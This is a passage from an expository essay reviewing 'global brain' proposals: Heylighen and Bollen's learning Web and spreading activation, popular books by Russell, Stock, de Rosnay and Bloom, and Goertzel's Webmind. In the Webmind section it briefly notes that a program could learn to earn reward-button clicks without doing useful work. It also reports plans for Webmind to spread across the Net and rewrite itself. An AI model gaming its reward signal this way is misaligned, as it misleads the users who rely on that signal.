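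They had used data from the human experiments to build the map. In the 1998 paper they conceded that this seems circular, but argued that any sufficiently structured map would have worked, because the question was only whether the networks would recover it. That reply is fair, but the simulation shows only that the rules can recover the associations of a single simulated user who never loses interest and whose associations never change. Bollen's original worry was whether the human-trained networks matched what the visitors thought, and the simulation does not settle that.

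Heylighen returned to that worry in 2001. He compared the noun network with published word association norms, which record the first thing that comes to mind when people hear a word. The correlations were positive where the two data sets overlapped, but the overlap was so small that he called this "hardly" a reliable validation. Bollen then ran a smaller experiment with the 40 most frequent Dutch nouns. He asked Flemish psychology students to draw lines on a screen between words they considered related, then compared the average of their drawings with a network trained by browsing. Heylighen reports a strong correlation but gives no figure. This is the best evidence that browsing can reveal people's associations, at least for a few dozen common words.

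None of these studies measured whether people found information faster. Bollen and Heylighen expected people to search more efficiently in a network organized the way they think, and in 1998 they called this "a very plausible assertion". They had admitted in 1997 that reliability and validity would have been much harder to measure with real pages, whose links may indicate little about their content.

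### Spreading activation and the dog that licks mirrors

The third stage was thinking, and here Heylighen and Bollen began with a weakness of keyword search. A search for "pet" and "disease" misses a page about the illnesses of animals, and it may return a page about PET scans. They proposed to use spreading activation, in which each word of the query receives a score that flows along the links to related words and documents. If $a_i(t)$ is the score of node $i$ after $t$ steps, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from $i$ to $j$, the next score of node $j$ is a weighted sum:

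$$a_j(t+1) = \sum_i a_i(t)\, w_{ij}$$

Each node multiplies the score of every node that links to it by the strength of that link, then adds up the results. The process repeats until a good enough answer appears or the scores become too small.

Their example is a dog that regularly licks the mirror at home. The owner wonders whether this is a symptom of a disease, and searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror". Perhaps no document describes dogs licking mirrors, but one explains that certain animals like to touch glass surfaces. A keyword search would miss that document. Spreading activation would move from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and from all three to the document.

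The numbers in this example of the sum are invented, since Heylighen and Bollen give none. Each of the three query words starts with a score of 1. The link from "dog" to "animal" has a strength of 0.6, the link from "mirror" to "glass" 0.5, and the link from "licking" to "touching" 0.4. After one step, "animal" has a score of 0.6, "glass" 0.5 and "touching" 0.4. If each of these has a link of strength 0.5 to the document, the document receives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75 in the second step. A document linked only to "glass", at the same strength, would receive 0.25.

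Summing gives higher scores to documents that several ideas link to, but a document can score well without links from all of them. A popular general page about dogs, with a link of strength 0.8 from "dog", would get 0.8 in the first step and rank above the useful document. Heylighen and Bollen relied on a smart program to correct for this, for instance by giving priority to documents about diseases because the owner is worried. But the program would have to work out what the owner is worried about, which is much of the problem.

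Bollen and Heylighen tried the method on the noun network. "Control" and "society" together led to "government", and "paper" and "education" led to "book". Heylighen compared this with a French television game in which players guess a word from clues. He wrote that the network seemed to play "about as well as a human player" within its 150 words, but he gave no scores. In another trial, a simulated searcher started at a random noun, followed the links most closely associated with a target word, and usually reached the target very quickly.

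On the real Web, software agents would spread the activation. An agent is a program that acts on its own for a user, and these would travel from server to server with a description of what the user wanted. Heylighen and Bollen compared this to the call of a bat, which goes out blindly in all directions and comes back only from objects worth knowing about. When several links looked promising, an agent would copy itself and divide its activation among the copies. If copies met at the same document, their activations would add up. To keep the copies from multiplying out of control, each agent would start with a limited supply of activation, perhaps in proportion to the computing resources the user was willing to commit.

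### Metarationality, and what the users would supply

In the last stage, the Web would discover things that nobody had written down. If a search showed that most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, a smart Web might infer that mirror-licking is a symptom and predict the disease in new cases. Heylighen and Bollen believed that statistics and machine learning already offered suitable techniques, but that these "still lack integration". The network would need a model of how new models arise and how to choose the better ones.

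The dog example also shows how such discoveries could go wrong. Vets write up sick dogs, but hardly anybody publishes a report about a healthy dog that licks mirrors. A program that counted only documented cases would therefore tend to link harmless behavior to disease. Scientists know about this bias because they know why people write reports, but a table of associations does not contain that knowledge.

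Heylighen and Bollen had no experiment on metarationality. They had tested learning on human users, but only with single words, and had tried thinking only as a kind of word game on the same small network. The associative memory needed no test because it described the existing Web. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, Heylighen wrote that a super-brain alone would not be a metasystem transition. That would also require a higher level that steers the thinking of individuals, which he looked for in the continuous creation and improvement of knowledge. By his account, metarationality was the stage that would have made the Web more than a useful tool, but it had the least evidence.

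Heylighen and Bollen also wanted to connect people more closely to the network. If the Web found a gap or contradiction in its knowledge, it would identify the people most likely to understand the issue and ask them. Eventually, implants might carry a thought from a person's brain to the Web and bring it back enriched. They expected little of the conflict that Heylighen and Campbell had described, because knowledge does not lose value when people share it. They allowed for exceptions, such as inventors who want payment for their work, and suggested that these people could be paid through very small charges to very many users. They thought it impossible to predict whether a shared brain would also give humanity shared goals.

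### The claim that users remove AI's knowledge bottleneck

Heylighen and Bollen knew that artificial intelligence had a forty-year history of unfulfilled promises, and they argued that their model avoided the main causes. The most important was the knowledge bottleneck, the need for programmers to enter by hand the enormous number of common-sense facts that intelligent behaviour requires. In 2001 Heylighen cited the Cyc project, led by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which had spent thousands of years of combined labour on this without reaching its aims. On the Web, millions of people were already adding knowledge. Heylighen and Bollen also thought that by using loose associations they would not have to write knowledge as precise rules, and that users would reject whatever was inadequate.

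The noun experiments give some support to this argument. Nobody would volunteer to rate 22,500 pairs of words, but about 250 sessions of ten easy choices each produced a fairly good set of links. Heylighen proposed to extract associations from written text as well. The strength of the link from one word to another would be the share of documents containing the first that also contain the second:

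$$a_{ij} = \frac{N(w_i\ \&\ w_j)}{N(w_i)}$$

Here $N$ counts documents. From the numbers of results Google reported, he calculated 0.066 from "penguin" to "ice" and 0.010 from "ice" to "penguin". The first number should be larger, since penguins make people think of ice more than ice makes them think of penguins.

Associations are only one part of the knowledge that AI lacked. In Heylighen's example, a link between "seagull" and "river" helps a program guess that a seagull on a bank is beside the water, but it does not show what seagulls do there. Heylighen and Bollen partly recognized this in 1996, when they suggested giving some links explicit meanings, such as "is a" or "has part", so that the Web could list all diseases that attack pet mammals that don't eat meat. The learning rules cannot supply those meanings, because a click records only that somebody went from one page to another.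 Someone would have to label the links, which brings back part of the bottleneck.

Heylighen and Bollen called their model a "relatively prudent extrapolation" of existing technology, but wrote that it would become clear only in the next few years whether the change of approach was enough.

### The missing protocol

The experiments were much easier to run than a learning Web would have been, because one program on one computer could record every move a visitor made. On the Web, pages sit on different servers, and the protocol between browsers and servers did not give any server a visitor's whole path.

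Suppose a user goes from a "cat" page in Brussels to a "dog" page in Berkeley and then to a "garden" page in Tokyo. On arrival in Tokyo, the browser sends the address of the "dog" page in a line called "Referer", so the Tokyo server can strengthen a link from "garden" back to "dog" without help from the other servers. Transitivity, which would strengthen the link from "cat" to "garden", is harder to apply. The browser would also have to send the address of the page before last, and the Tokyo server would have to notify the one in Brussels. HTTP, the Web's standard protocol, provided for neither step.

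The server in Brussels would then have to show the new link. Web authors write their links into the text of a page, where a program cannot easily change them. Bollen and Heylighen pointed to Hyper-G, a rival to the Web that stored links separately from documents, so a server could add a list of learned links at the bottom of a page. They thought this method would not stifle unusual associations, because the page author's own links would stay unchanged.

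With real pages, an attractive title can lead to a useless text, so in 1996 Bollen and Heylighen suggested withholding the bonus when users turned back at once. By 2001 Heylighen wanted the bonus to depend on reading time. Visits shorter than about five seconds would earn nothing, and the bonus would level off after a few minutes in case the reader had stepped away. He also proposed extending transitivity to longer paths, with the bonus halving at each further step.

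Bollen and Heylighen called the changes to the protocols "minor technical adjustments". The changes may have been technically minor, but they needed the consent of everyone who made browsers and ran servers. Page owners would have to let strangers' computers influence which links appeared on their pages, and a dishonest server could send false reports of visits to promote its own pages. Early adopters would gain little until many others had joined. The Web never adopted such a protocol, although Heylighen's five-year forecast in *New Scientist* depended on one. At the end of 2005, *Learning Webs*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, still described the extension to the whole Web as something that "might produce" a network similar to a global brain.

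Bollen and Heylighen looked for a method that could work without a central database, although such a database could have avoided the need for agreement. In 1997 they wrote that the Web had no level of control above the individual server, and that systems relying on extensive information stored apart from the pages, such as users' ratings, would be "very difficult or even impossible" to implement on it. In the super-brain paper they observed that search engines worked from an index on a single computer, and they proposed using agents to extend such methods to the whole Web. Yet their own network of nouns was a central database, and all their results from human visitors depended on it.

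Heylighen's 2001 paper suggests a compromise that uses the logs websites already keep. A site's log records which pages each visitor opened and when, so its owner can reconstruct the paths and calculate all the bonuses without a new protocol. But each log covers only one site, so doing the same for the whole Web would require somebody to collect the links and clicks in one place, as search companies later did.

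## Books on a planetary organism by Russell, Stock, de Rosnay and Bloom

General readers met the global brain in popular books, four of which had the most to say about a planetary organism. Peter Russell hoped the organism would soon awaken. Gregory Stock thought it had formed within the last century or so, Joël de Rosnay saw it as an embryo, and Howard Bloom believed it was more than three billion years old. Such wide disagreement suggests that the four writers had no common test for whether a planetary organism exists.

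### Russell: ten billion minds, and a change of heart

Russell's book was published under two titles. His British publisher liked *The Awakening Earth*, but the American one had test-marketed *The Global Brain* and thought it would sell better. Russell dates the first edition to 1982 in the *Preface* to the third edition. *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives 1983, which is probably the date of the American edition.

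Russell had studied computer science at Cambridge, where in 1970 he sent commands from one computer to another. In 1975 he read an article by the chemist James Lovelock, who suggested that life on Earth regulates the planet to keep it habitable, an idea known as Gaia. Russell wondered what humanity contributed to this system. Since people surpass other species at communicating and processing information, he concluded that they were its nervous system. He took the idea of a collective awakening from Teilhard, who had expected it to take thousands of years, but Russell thought accelerating technology could bring it very soon.

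Russell explained how this organism would arise with the ten-billion argument that Mayer-Kress and Barczys later borrowed. An admirer's summary, PCI's *The Global Brain*, describes the result as a "Gaiafield", which would join ten billion conscious people in a selfless superorganism that cares for the planet. Russell asked individuals to change themselves. Heylighen, who maintained the list of references at Principia Cybernetica Web, called this a "New Age" vision and noted that Russell wrote more about meditation and similar techniques than about evolution or technology.

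The two halves of Russell's account are hard to reconcile. If connecting ten billion people is enough, they don't need to meditate or become less selfish first, and if they do, the number explains little. By 2007 Russell leaned towards the view that people must change first. He wrote that the outcome was "far from certain" and that humanity might soon become extinct if people kept following their short-term interests. Countries had replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer with little disruption, but he expected giving up fossil fuels to be far harder, because people knew what to do but lacked the will.

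In the same preface he wrote that the global brain he had predicted "has today become a reality", citing e-mail, search engines and virtual worlds. But he still regarded the change in human attitudes as unfinished.

### Stock: a body that already exists

Stock called his organism Metaman. In excerpts from his 1993 book reproduced on organism.earth, he presents it as the latest step in a series in which simpler things combined into more complex ones. Bacteria arose when a membrane enclosed a set of chemical reactions. Different bacteria then joined to make complex cells, and clusters of sister cells became animals. In his view, people are now combining with their crops, livestock and machines. He counts machines as part of the organism, just as shells and teeth are part of an animal although they are not alive.

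Natural selection needs a population, but there is only one Metaman. Stock answers that selection happens inside Metaman, as people design new things on purpose, try them out as models and rearrange cities or industries without waiting for random mutations. In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a review of the book, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that this process is perhaps a million times as fast as Darwinian evolution. But market competition selects products and companies and does not directly select what is good for Metaman as a whole, so the conflicts that Heylighen and Campbell described remain.

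Stock thought individuals benefited from being part of Metaman. He pointed out that an average person in a rich country can hear the best musicians and eat fresh fruit in winter, which earlier kings would have envied. He also argued that people could express their individuality more fully inside Metaman. But he thought individuals had little control over its long-term direction, and according to Kirkus Reviews (1993), he believed privacy must yield to Metaman's need for data.

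Stock thought Metaman could already think. Its brain consisted of networks such as science, government and business, in which people and computers gather information, interpret it and act on it. He was more cautious about consciousness, writing that Metaman "may evolve a sort of planetary 'consciousness'" as more knowledge became electronic and it observed itself more closely. But self-monitoring alone cannot be enough for consciousness, since a thermostat also measures a room's temperature and acts on the result.

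Publishers Weekly's reviewer was not persuaded by Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) that Metaman was "anything more than a metaphor". To answer this objection, Stock would need to name something that an organism does and a merely interdependent economy does not.

Moravec accepted the idea of a planetary organism but thought Stock should have discussed the danger of depending on a single one. He saw global depressions, speculative bubbles and nationwide power failures as hints of breakdowns that might start inside a system nobody fully understood. He wrote that he would have more confidence once there were several Metamen, spread across the solar system or around nearby stars.

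He also noticed that Stock first suggested that humans would remain part of Metaman indefinitely, but later described technologies that would probably reshape or replace them. Moravec expected automation to keep pushing people out of productive work, leaving them to hope for a "comfortable retirement" or help in rebuilding themselves into something more useful. A sympathetic reader could thus accept nearly all of Stock's argument and still conclude that the organism would outgrow the people in it.

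### De Rosnay: an organism with a fever

De Rosnay's *The Symbiotic Man* was a bestseller in France in 1995, five years before the English edition. He called the planetary organism the Cybiont. In *Homo symbioticus*, a review of the German edition, Richard Resch (1999) explains that people are its cells and the internet is the embryo of its brain. The organism eats carbohydrates, fossil fuels and electricity. It is also ill. Global warming is its fever, and the hole in the ozone layer is its skin cancer.

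De Rosnay blamed the illness on an economy that lets people use up natural resources and dump waste without paying for the damage. He wanted governments to put a price on ecological harm, rely on renewable resources and subtract the cost of depleted natural resources from gross domestic product. He considered the computer ideal for monitoring and steering the whole system. Stock was warier of steering, and compared planetary regulation to a dial for setting one's own pulse, which would soon become a burden because it would demand constant attention.

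De Rosnay also expected a "new humanism", in which solidarity would replace competition. He thought this change would come mostly by itself, as networks gave people a stronger sense of belonging to a wider community. Resch objected that an egoist who can free-ride on the efforts of others would still have no reason to change. He added that de Rosnay implicitly conceded the point by asking for regulation and education, since people who already understood their own interests would need neither.

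Resch also complained that de Rosnay's reliance on chaos theory led to a kind of biological determinism. This is less convincing, because de Rosnay recommended regulation and education, which are political choices, and would hardly have done so if he had thought that biology settled everything. The free-rider objection does not depend on that dispute. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Symbiotic Man* (2000) made a similar point about people's willingness to sacrifice private interests, and also complained that de Rosnay had not thought deeply about what consciousness is.

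That second criticism matters because de Rosnay did predict a conscious organism. In July 2001, in the summary of a talk to the Global Brain Group, he described people as the neurons of the Cybiont, with links between them that grow stronger or weaker, as connections do in Hebb's theory of learning. Bookmarks, address books and hyperlinks would stabilize some parts of the internet, just as a developing nervous system keeps some of its connections. Heylighen and Bollen had turned Hebb's idea into numerical rules they could test, whereas de Rosnay used it in his summary only as a comparison. He relied on another model for the step from a network to a living, conscious whole.

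### Buttons, threads and the 50 links

The model comes from Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist who used it to think about the origin of life. In the model, a large number of buttons lie on a floor, and someone repeatedly picks two at random and ties them together with a thread. At first there are only pairs and small clusters. When the number of threads reaches half the number of buttons, a giant cluster suddenly starts to form. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. The freezing of water is another example.

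The threshold is one half because each thread has two ends. With $N$ buttons and $T$ threads, the average button has

$$c = \frac{2T}{N}$$

threads attached to it, and $c$ equals 1 when $T$ is half of $N$. Suppose someone picks up a button and follows its threads outward. In a large random network, each newly reached button leads on average to $c$ further ones. If $c$ is below 1, the trail soon dies out. If it is above 1, the trail can keep branching until it takes in a sizeable share of all the buttons. That share, $S$, satisfies

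$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

The solutions show how quickly the cluster grows and how soon it stops growing:

| Threads per button | Average threads attached to a button | Share of buttons in the giant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | almost none |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 25 | 50 | practically all |

De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and tentatively suggested that the threshold might again be 0.5. He put the internet of 2001 at 400 million users, 170 million host computers and an average of 50 links per site. With these numbers, he wrote, new properties "will certainly emerge". He then imagined 2 billion users, 800 million hosts and 500 links per site, and thought the likely result was a new form of life becoming "progressively conscious of its own existence".

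His own figures undermine the forecast. If each site has 50 outgoing links, there are 50 threads per button, a hundred times the threshold. If the 50 include incoming links, each link is counted twice and the ratio is 25, still fifty times the threshold. Even at the lower ratio, the model predicts that the giant cluster would include all 170 million sites, so ten times as many links per site could not enlarge it. The phase transition would have happened when the average site had about one link, so any new property that depended on it should have appeared long before 2001.

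De Rosnay's 50 links were "bookmarks and email addresses" rather than hyperlinks, and they connect people to sites and to one another. If such links count, so should the addresses in a paper notebook. Most people have always known far more than one other person, so networks of acquaintances would have passed the threshold long before computers existed.

The model also leaves out what the threads do. Kauffman was interested in molecules that speed up one another's formation, and a big enough set of them might keep itself going because every link stands for a chemical effect. A bookmark only records that somebody may want to return to a page. The giant cluster shows that a path exists between two sites, but not whether useful information travels along it or whether anything combines that information into a decision.

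Hyperlinks also differ from Kauffman's threads because they lead only one way. If people placed them at random, a large core of pages that could all reach one another would need an average of one link per page, twice Kauffman's ratio, and de Rosnay's 50 would still be ample. But measurements of the Web show that authors tend to link to well-known pages and pages on their own subject, and that many pages have no outgoing links.

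In 2000 the computer scientist Andrei Broder and colleagues published a survey of the Web's links. When they ignored the direction of the links, most of the pages formed one giant cluster, as the picture of buttons and threads would suggest. When they followed links only forward, as a reader has to, only part of the Web formed a core whose pages could all reach one another. Some pages led into the core but could not be reached from it, and others could be reached from it but had no path back. De Rosnay was therefore right that the Web was highly connected, but it was less connected than that picture implies, and neither result is evidence of a mind.

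### Bloom: a brain older than animals

Bloom thought that the global brain had existed almost since life began, so his theory did not require a phase transition. Kirkus Reviews summarized his *Global Brain* (2000) as arguing that all creatures belong to a worldwide "learning machine". According to Publishers Weekly, he describes the development of life as a series of achievements in collective information processing. The internet is a late addition to this process.

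In Bloom's account, a group learns through five kinds of mechanism:

- Conformity enforcers make members similar enough to work together.
- Diversity generators keep some members different, so that the group has alternatives to try.
- Inner judges are biological reactions that reward individuals who seem useful to the group and weaken those who do not.
- Resource shifters give wealth, influence and attention to the successful.
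- Intergroup tournaments make groups compete, which forces each of them to improve.

Heylighen also wanted variety in a global brain, but Bloom's version is harsher on individuals. Bloom wrote that "each of us is an hypothesis in a larger mind", and a mind that learns has to drop the hypotheses that fail. The evolutionary geneticist Gabriel Dover, in *Like to mix with stars?*, enjoyed Bloom's "enormous panache" but was not sure he liked being a hypothesis. The five mechanisms don't require consciousness, so a colony of bacteria could have all of them without being aware of anything.

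Reviewers objected mainly to Bloom's reliance on group selection, which is evolution through competition between whole groups. Heylighen and Campbell thought group selection usually worked too slowly to make people cooperate. In *Conformity, Diversity, and the Global Brain*, a review for a Stanford course, Sara Wampler points out that Darwinian accounts of human life usually concern individuals. Even "social Darwinism" usually describes how some people rise within a society. Publishers Weekly called group selection a minority view among evolutionists, and Kirkus Reviews thought Bloom's case for it required "a considerable leap of faith". The Kirkus reviewer also expected few physicists to accept his account of how matter formed in the early universe.

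Bloom knew that he was in the minority. In *Biology, Evolution and the Global Brain*, the first part of a series of articles that preceded the book, he wrote that specialists in evolution would "sneer" at the assumptions behind the global brain. He blamed the theory of individual selection, which he thought had once been useful but now narrowed their view. He was right that the issue affects the whole idea, because if selection rarely favours the good of a group, people who expect humanity to become an organism need some other force that makes its members cooperate.

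But even if Bloom were right about group selection, it would not supply that force, because humanity as a whole has no rivals, as Heylighen and Campbell had recognized. Bloom's fifth mechanism is competition between groups, so if humanity united, its global brain would no longer have the tournaments that, on his account, help it learn.

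## Goertzel's Creating Internet Intelligence

Unlike Russell, Stock, de Rosnay and Bloom, who described a planetary organism, Goertzel proposed to build its mind. *Creating Internet Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2001) is a plan for software that would think on the internet and eventually turn the whole network into a global brain. Goertzel submitted the book in 2000, and Kluwer published it on 31 December 2001. It grew out of an online book, *Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999), which he wrote between March 1997 and March 1999. He took the word "wild" from the philosopher Kent Palmer and used it for a fourth stage of computing, after data, programs and networks, in which intelligence emerges on the network.

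The plan centred on a program called Webmind. Goertzel and some friends founded Webmind Inc. in 1997 to build it. The company employed 50 scientists and engineers at its peak and failed in March 2001. The following month, Goertzel (2001) explained in *Webmind* how the program was meant to work and how far the team had got.

### Intelligence as the pursuit of complex goals

Goertzel defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". The definition covers only behaviour, so it applies to a brain, a program or a network. He rejected the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a written conversation, as a guide for engineers. Webmind would have no human body, and he saw no point in making it pretend to have one. He also thought an IQ test for programs would be premature, since IQ tests work badly even across human cultures.

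His director of research, Pei Wang, defined intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to work and adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. An intelligent system in his sense has limited computing power, must meet deadlines, makes guesses, accepts any new knowledge it can represent, and reorganizes its memory as it learns. Goertzel thought that any physical system able to achieve complex goals would need most of these properties. He suspected that someone could prove this mathematically, but he did not try.

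The first full version of Webmind was supposed to converse in simple English, learn what its users wanted, exchange ideas with other AI systems and write up its conclusions. It would also adjust its own settings and predict economic, political and consumer data from numbers and news. Goertzel believed these goals were complex enough to make the program intelligent, but admitted that this was ultimately a subjective decision.

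By this definition, a network cannot be intelligent unless it has goals. Heylighen and Bollen's learning Web would have helped its users reach their goals without needing any of its own. Goertzel gave Webmind the goal of being happy from the start. Its happiness would rise when the people talking to it were happy, when it discovered something interesting, and when a user clicked a reward button. The button is a questionable measure, because a clever program might learn to get clicks without doing anything useful.

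### A mind made of patterns

Goertzel named his theory of mind the psynet model, from "psy" for mind and "net" for network. It starts from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who proposed a single law of mind, that ideas spread to related ideas and lose intensity but become more general as they spread. Goertzel read this as a description of a memory in which every idea actively and continually works on the ideas associated with it, whereas the words in Heylighen and Bollen's network were more passive.

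Goertzel first called the active units "magicians" and later "actors". An actor can transform, create or destroy other actors, and many actors work by recognizing patterns in the world or in one another. *Artificial Selfhood* (1997), a chapter of his earlier book *From Complexity to Creativity*, describes the mind as a "soup" of such processes that settle into stable patterns of activity called attractors.

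In Goertzel's example, a mind sees many birds flying, and some of its actors recognize what these memories have in common and create a new actor, "birds fly". Attention then passes from this actor to others related to it. In the model, a thought or a feeling is a group of actors that keep re-creating each other. These groups arrange themselves in what Goertzel called a dual network. They are linked by association, so that birds might be close to nests and sky, and also ordered in a hierarchy, in which birds would come under animals and above sparrows.

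No mind can keep everything, so it deletes most individual sightings of flying birds and keeps "birds fly". It makes up for the loss by reasoning, so it can conclude from "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall" that birds can fall, even if it has no memory of a falling bird. Goertzel described the mind's development as evolution by natural selection because the mind constantly creates actors and deletes the least useful ones.

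Goertzel used arithmetic to explain why short-term memory has to be small. Short-term memory combines a few items in as many ways as possible, and $N$ items can form $2^N$ groups. Seven items, roughly the usual estimate of human short-term memory capacity, can form 128 groups. Twenty can form more than a million, and thirty more than a billion.

In this model, the self is also a pattern. Some actors try to recognize the mind as a whole, but they have little evidence to work from, because the mind has forgotten most of its past. Goertzel thought a mind would find this much easier among others of its kind, which could tell it how it appeared to them. He therefore wanted a community of Webminds, and the internet was the obvious place for one.

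The theory made an internet mind possible in principle because it identifies a mind with a pattern of organization, not with brain tissue. Goertzel (1999), in *Mind as Network and Emergence*, wrote that intelligence would not emerge from the internet exactly as it does from the brain, but that the two processes would have much in common. He also claimed that no earlier AI system met all the requirements he derived from the model. Even if true, this shows little about whether a system that met them would be intelligent. He expected the science of 2050 to include laws stating what every sufficiently intelligent system must have. Such laws would help explain why other programs failed, but an engineer would also need to know that a system with all the listed features would be intelligent.

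### Webmind, Webworld and a common language

Webmind's actors were pieces of software. Nodes stood for things such as words, texts, categories and procedures, and links for the relations between them. Programs called wanderers moved among the nodes and added links, while other programs spread attention. Goertzel counted about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link. One process merged or split important nodes to produce new concepts. Heylighen and Bollen had left this step for the last stage of their learning Web.

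The hardest part was learning schemas, which are small procedures for perceiving, acting or thinking. To find a good one, Webmind would assemble candidates from pieces that had worked before, combine and mutate the better ones, and use reasoning to judge how well each served a goal. This took an enormous amount of computing, but Webmind did not need the results immediately.

Goertzel therefore planned to send such work to Webworld, a lighter program that people would download and run on ordinary computers. Webmind would distribute problems to thousands or even millions of these machines, which would also exchange actors and messages. Webworld would be more complex than SETI@home, which already used volunteers' computers to search for signals from extraterrestrial life. By spreading Webworld, Webmind could "colonize the entire Net" instead of staying on a few clusters of powerful machines.

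Goertzel and Bugaj (2002), in *Webworld*, described a second use for Webworld in artificial life, meaning programs that move around and interact but cannot reason in complex ways or communicate effectively in language. They compared these programs, which would share the internet with minds, to animals in a digital world.

The minds needed a common language, which Goertzel called KNOW. In KNOW, his example sentence "John gives the book to Mary" becomes three statements: John gives Mary a particular object, the object is a book, and John is its author. The English sentence does not say that John is the author, so the translator must have had other information about him. A message format called the Agent Interaction Protocol would carry KNOW statements between Webminds and other programs.

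Goertzel's plan was easier to start than the learning Web, because a few Webminds could use KNOW among themselves before anyone else adopted it. KNOW could also express what a relation between two things means, but somebody had to write the statements. Goertzel intended to convert databases and have people enter common-sense facts by hand, which brought back the knowledge bottleneck. He argued that hand-written knowledge would serve only to speed up learning from experience. A "Baby Webmind" would learn mainly by handling computer files and talking with its human teachers.

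### An engineered cortex in a self-organizing network

Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected intelligence to emerge once enough people and computers were connected. Goertzel also relied on emergence, but he thought engineers had to build the part of the network from which it would spread. In a 2001 talk, he described Webmind as "the Cortex of the Global Brain".

Goertzel sketched how this cortex would fit into the internet of the next five years. Home computers would run either ordinary software or Webworld. Commercial servers would handle sales and stock. Clusters of AI servers, each a separate mind, would sell intelligence to the commercial servers and give the home computers problems to work on. Some clusters would be Webminds and others AI systems built by someone else. He wrote that no person, company or program could control the internet, but that people could guide it if they had an overall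 vision.

Goertzel and Heylighen disagreed about how much to guide the global brain. When he interviewed Heylighen for H+ Magazine, Goertzel said he planned to use powerful AI systems "to purposefully guide" the intelligence of the world's networks. Heylighen replied that the global brain was too complex for any designer to specify fully, though people could contribute mechanisms such as the Web or Wikipedia. Both wanted designers to help and expected the result to exceed the design, but Heylighen had in mind tools that everybody uses, while Goertzel wanted to add a mind with its own purposes.

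In 1994 Goertzel tried to grow a mind from a soup of simple processes, and it did not work. He concluded that he had been expecting one process to do the work of evolution, prenatal growth and learning. People are born with a great deal of structure already in their brains, so he built basic perception, node types and a starting arrangement into Webmind and left the rest to learning.

He thought most AI researchers made the opposite mistake and built separate abilities in the hope of joining them later. In his experience, the best way to build an ability alone was often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. He quoted a rough estimate by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence. Of those who did, Voss estimated, 80% thought it impossible or very distant, 80% of the remainder worked on narrow projects,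 and 80% of those left had the wrong concepts. That would leave about one researcher in 625 working on general intelligence with the right concepts. These guesses show how isolated the Webmind team felt.

### The agents that ignored their own intelligence

Goertzel tested letting agents evolve on the network as one alternative to designing a mind. With Yuri Macklakov, a colleague at Webmind Inc., and Vladimir Red'ko of the Russian Academy of Sciences, he wrote a computer model of agents living in an internet-like environment. The agents got food by solving tasks and could mate. The researchers also gave them some intelligent options, including three kinds of communication, learning by neural network, and the exchange of information between "friends".

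The agents did not use the intelligent options. According to the abstract kept by the Global Brain Institute, when food was plentiful the agents spent 80% of their time mating and 20% solving tasks for food. When food was scarce, they combined this routine with random search. The three researchers concluded that evolution finds the simplest possible solution, and they discussed how to change the model to make the intelligent options worth using.

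Red'ko had already described a likely reason in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Artificial Life Evolutionary Models* (1999). Most such models, he explained, have no explicit score for success. For example, agents reproduce when they are ready and die when they starve, so the most successful are those that leave the most descendants. He also wrote that learning usually takes an individual time and energy. If an agent can eat well by working a fifth of the time, learning uses time it could have spent mating, and its descendants will soon be outnumbered.

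Other models show that this result depends on the environment. Red'ko cites work by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which populations that could both learn and evolve adapted better than populations that could do only one. The result from Goertzel's team therefore does not rule out intelligence evolving on the internet. But it is evidence against the hope that intelligence will arise wherever many agents interact, because these agents had the necessary abilities and did better without them. It also suggests a problem for the wider plan, since simple programs that copied themselves quickly might outnumber the clever ones once other people's programs could compete on the network.

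### From a Web mind to a merged mind

Goertzel expected the global brain to arrive in two phases, each a metasystem transition. Turchin had defined such a transition by a new level of control. Goertzel described it as the point at which the whole comes to dominate the parts, meaning that events are best explained in terms of the whole. One can explain events in a puddle of single-celled organisms by looking at individual cells, but events in an animal are easier to explain in terms of the whole body. In 2001, people explained events on the internet by referring to particular websites, e-mail viruses or shopping programs. After the first transition, they would have to refer to the internet as a whole.

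This first phase would produce a "global Web mind". AI programs working for websites, users, companies and governments would interact so intensively that they formed something between a society and a single mind. Buyers and sellers would negotiate directly, with only information services between them. Goertzel bet that this would take "no more than ten years". In the online book he had allowed five to twenty, and had written that people would at first deal with the Web mind from outside, through computer terminals or virtual-reality headsets. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, he compared its arrival to a birth, but a more exciting one than usual, because the Web mind would be an entirely new kind of organism rather than a variation on existing creatures, as a human baby is.

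In the second phase, people and the Web mind would merge. An AI system would connect every thought people put into words with what other people and programs had said or were likely to say. This might involve implants or copying minds into computers, but did not require either. People who did most of their work and leisure on the internet would already be supplying the Web mind with their habits, and it would shape their behaviour in return. Goertzel expected this phase eventually to make the human race in its present form obsolete.

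Goertzel's criterion for a transition is too weak to establish that a mind exists, because markets and traffic jams also meet it and neither is a mind. Economists explain the price of oil by the whole market rather than by one driver filling a tank, and a traffic jam is easier to understand as a wave of slow cars than as thousands of separate decisions. By Goertzel's own definition, the internet would also need goals and the ability to achieve them in a complex environment. His AI servers would have goals, but many servers with different goals might behave more like a market than like a person.

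In an exchange on the Global Brain Group's mailing list, which Goertzel reproduced in the online book, Russell asked whether the growing global brain would be sane or insane, and compared humanity to a cancer that destroys its host. Goertzel answered that a global brain would be sane if its components understood one another. He treated this as an engineering problem, but worried that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. His answer does not address Russell's main concern, because a system whose parts work together perfectly can still harm everything around it.

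### Why self-improvement would take years

Goertzel expected Webmind eventually to rewrite its own program, and so to bring about the Singularity. If he could find new funding, he wrote in April 2001, the team would finish the first full version within 9 to 24 months, and would enable the program to rewrite itself within another couple of years. Goertzel listed four steps:

1. People build a fairly intelligent AI that can hold a conversation and learn from teachers.
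2. They teach it programming languages, algorithms and ways of organizing data.
3. It writes and improves simple programs.
4. With enough experience, it begins to improve itself.

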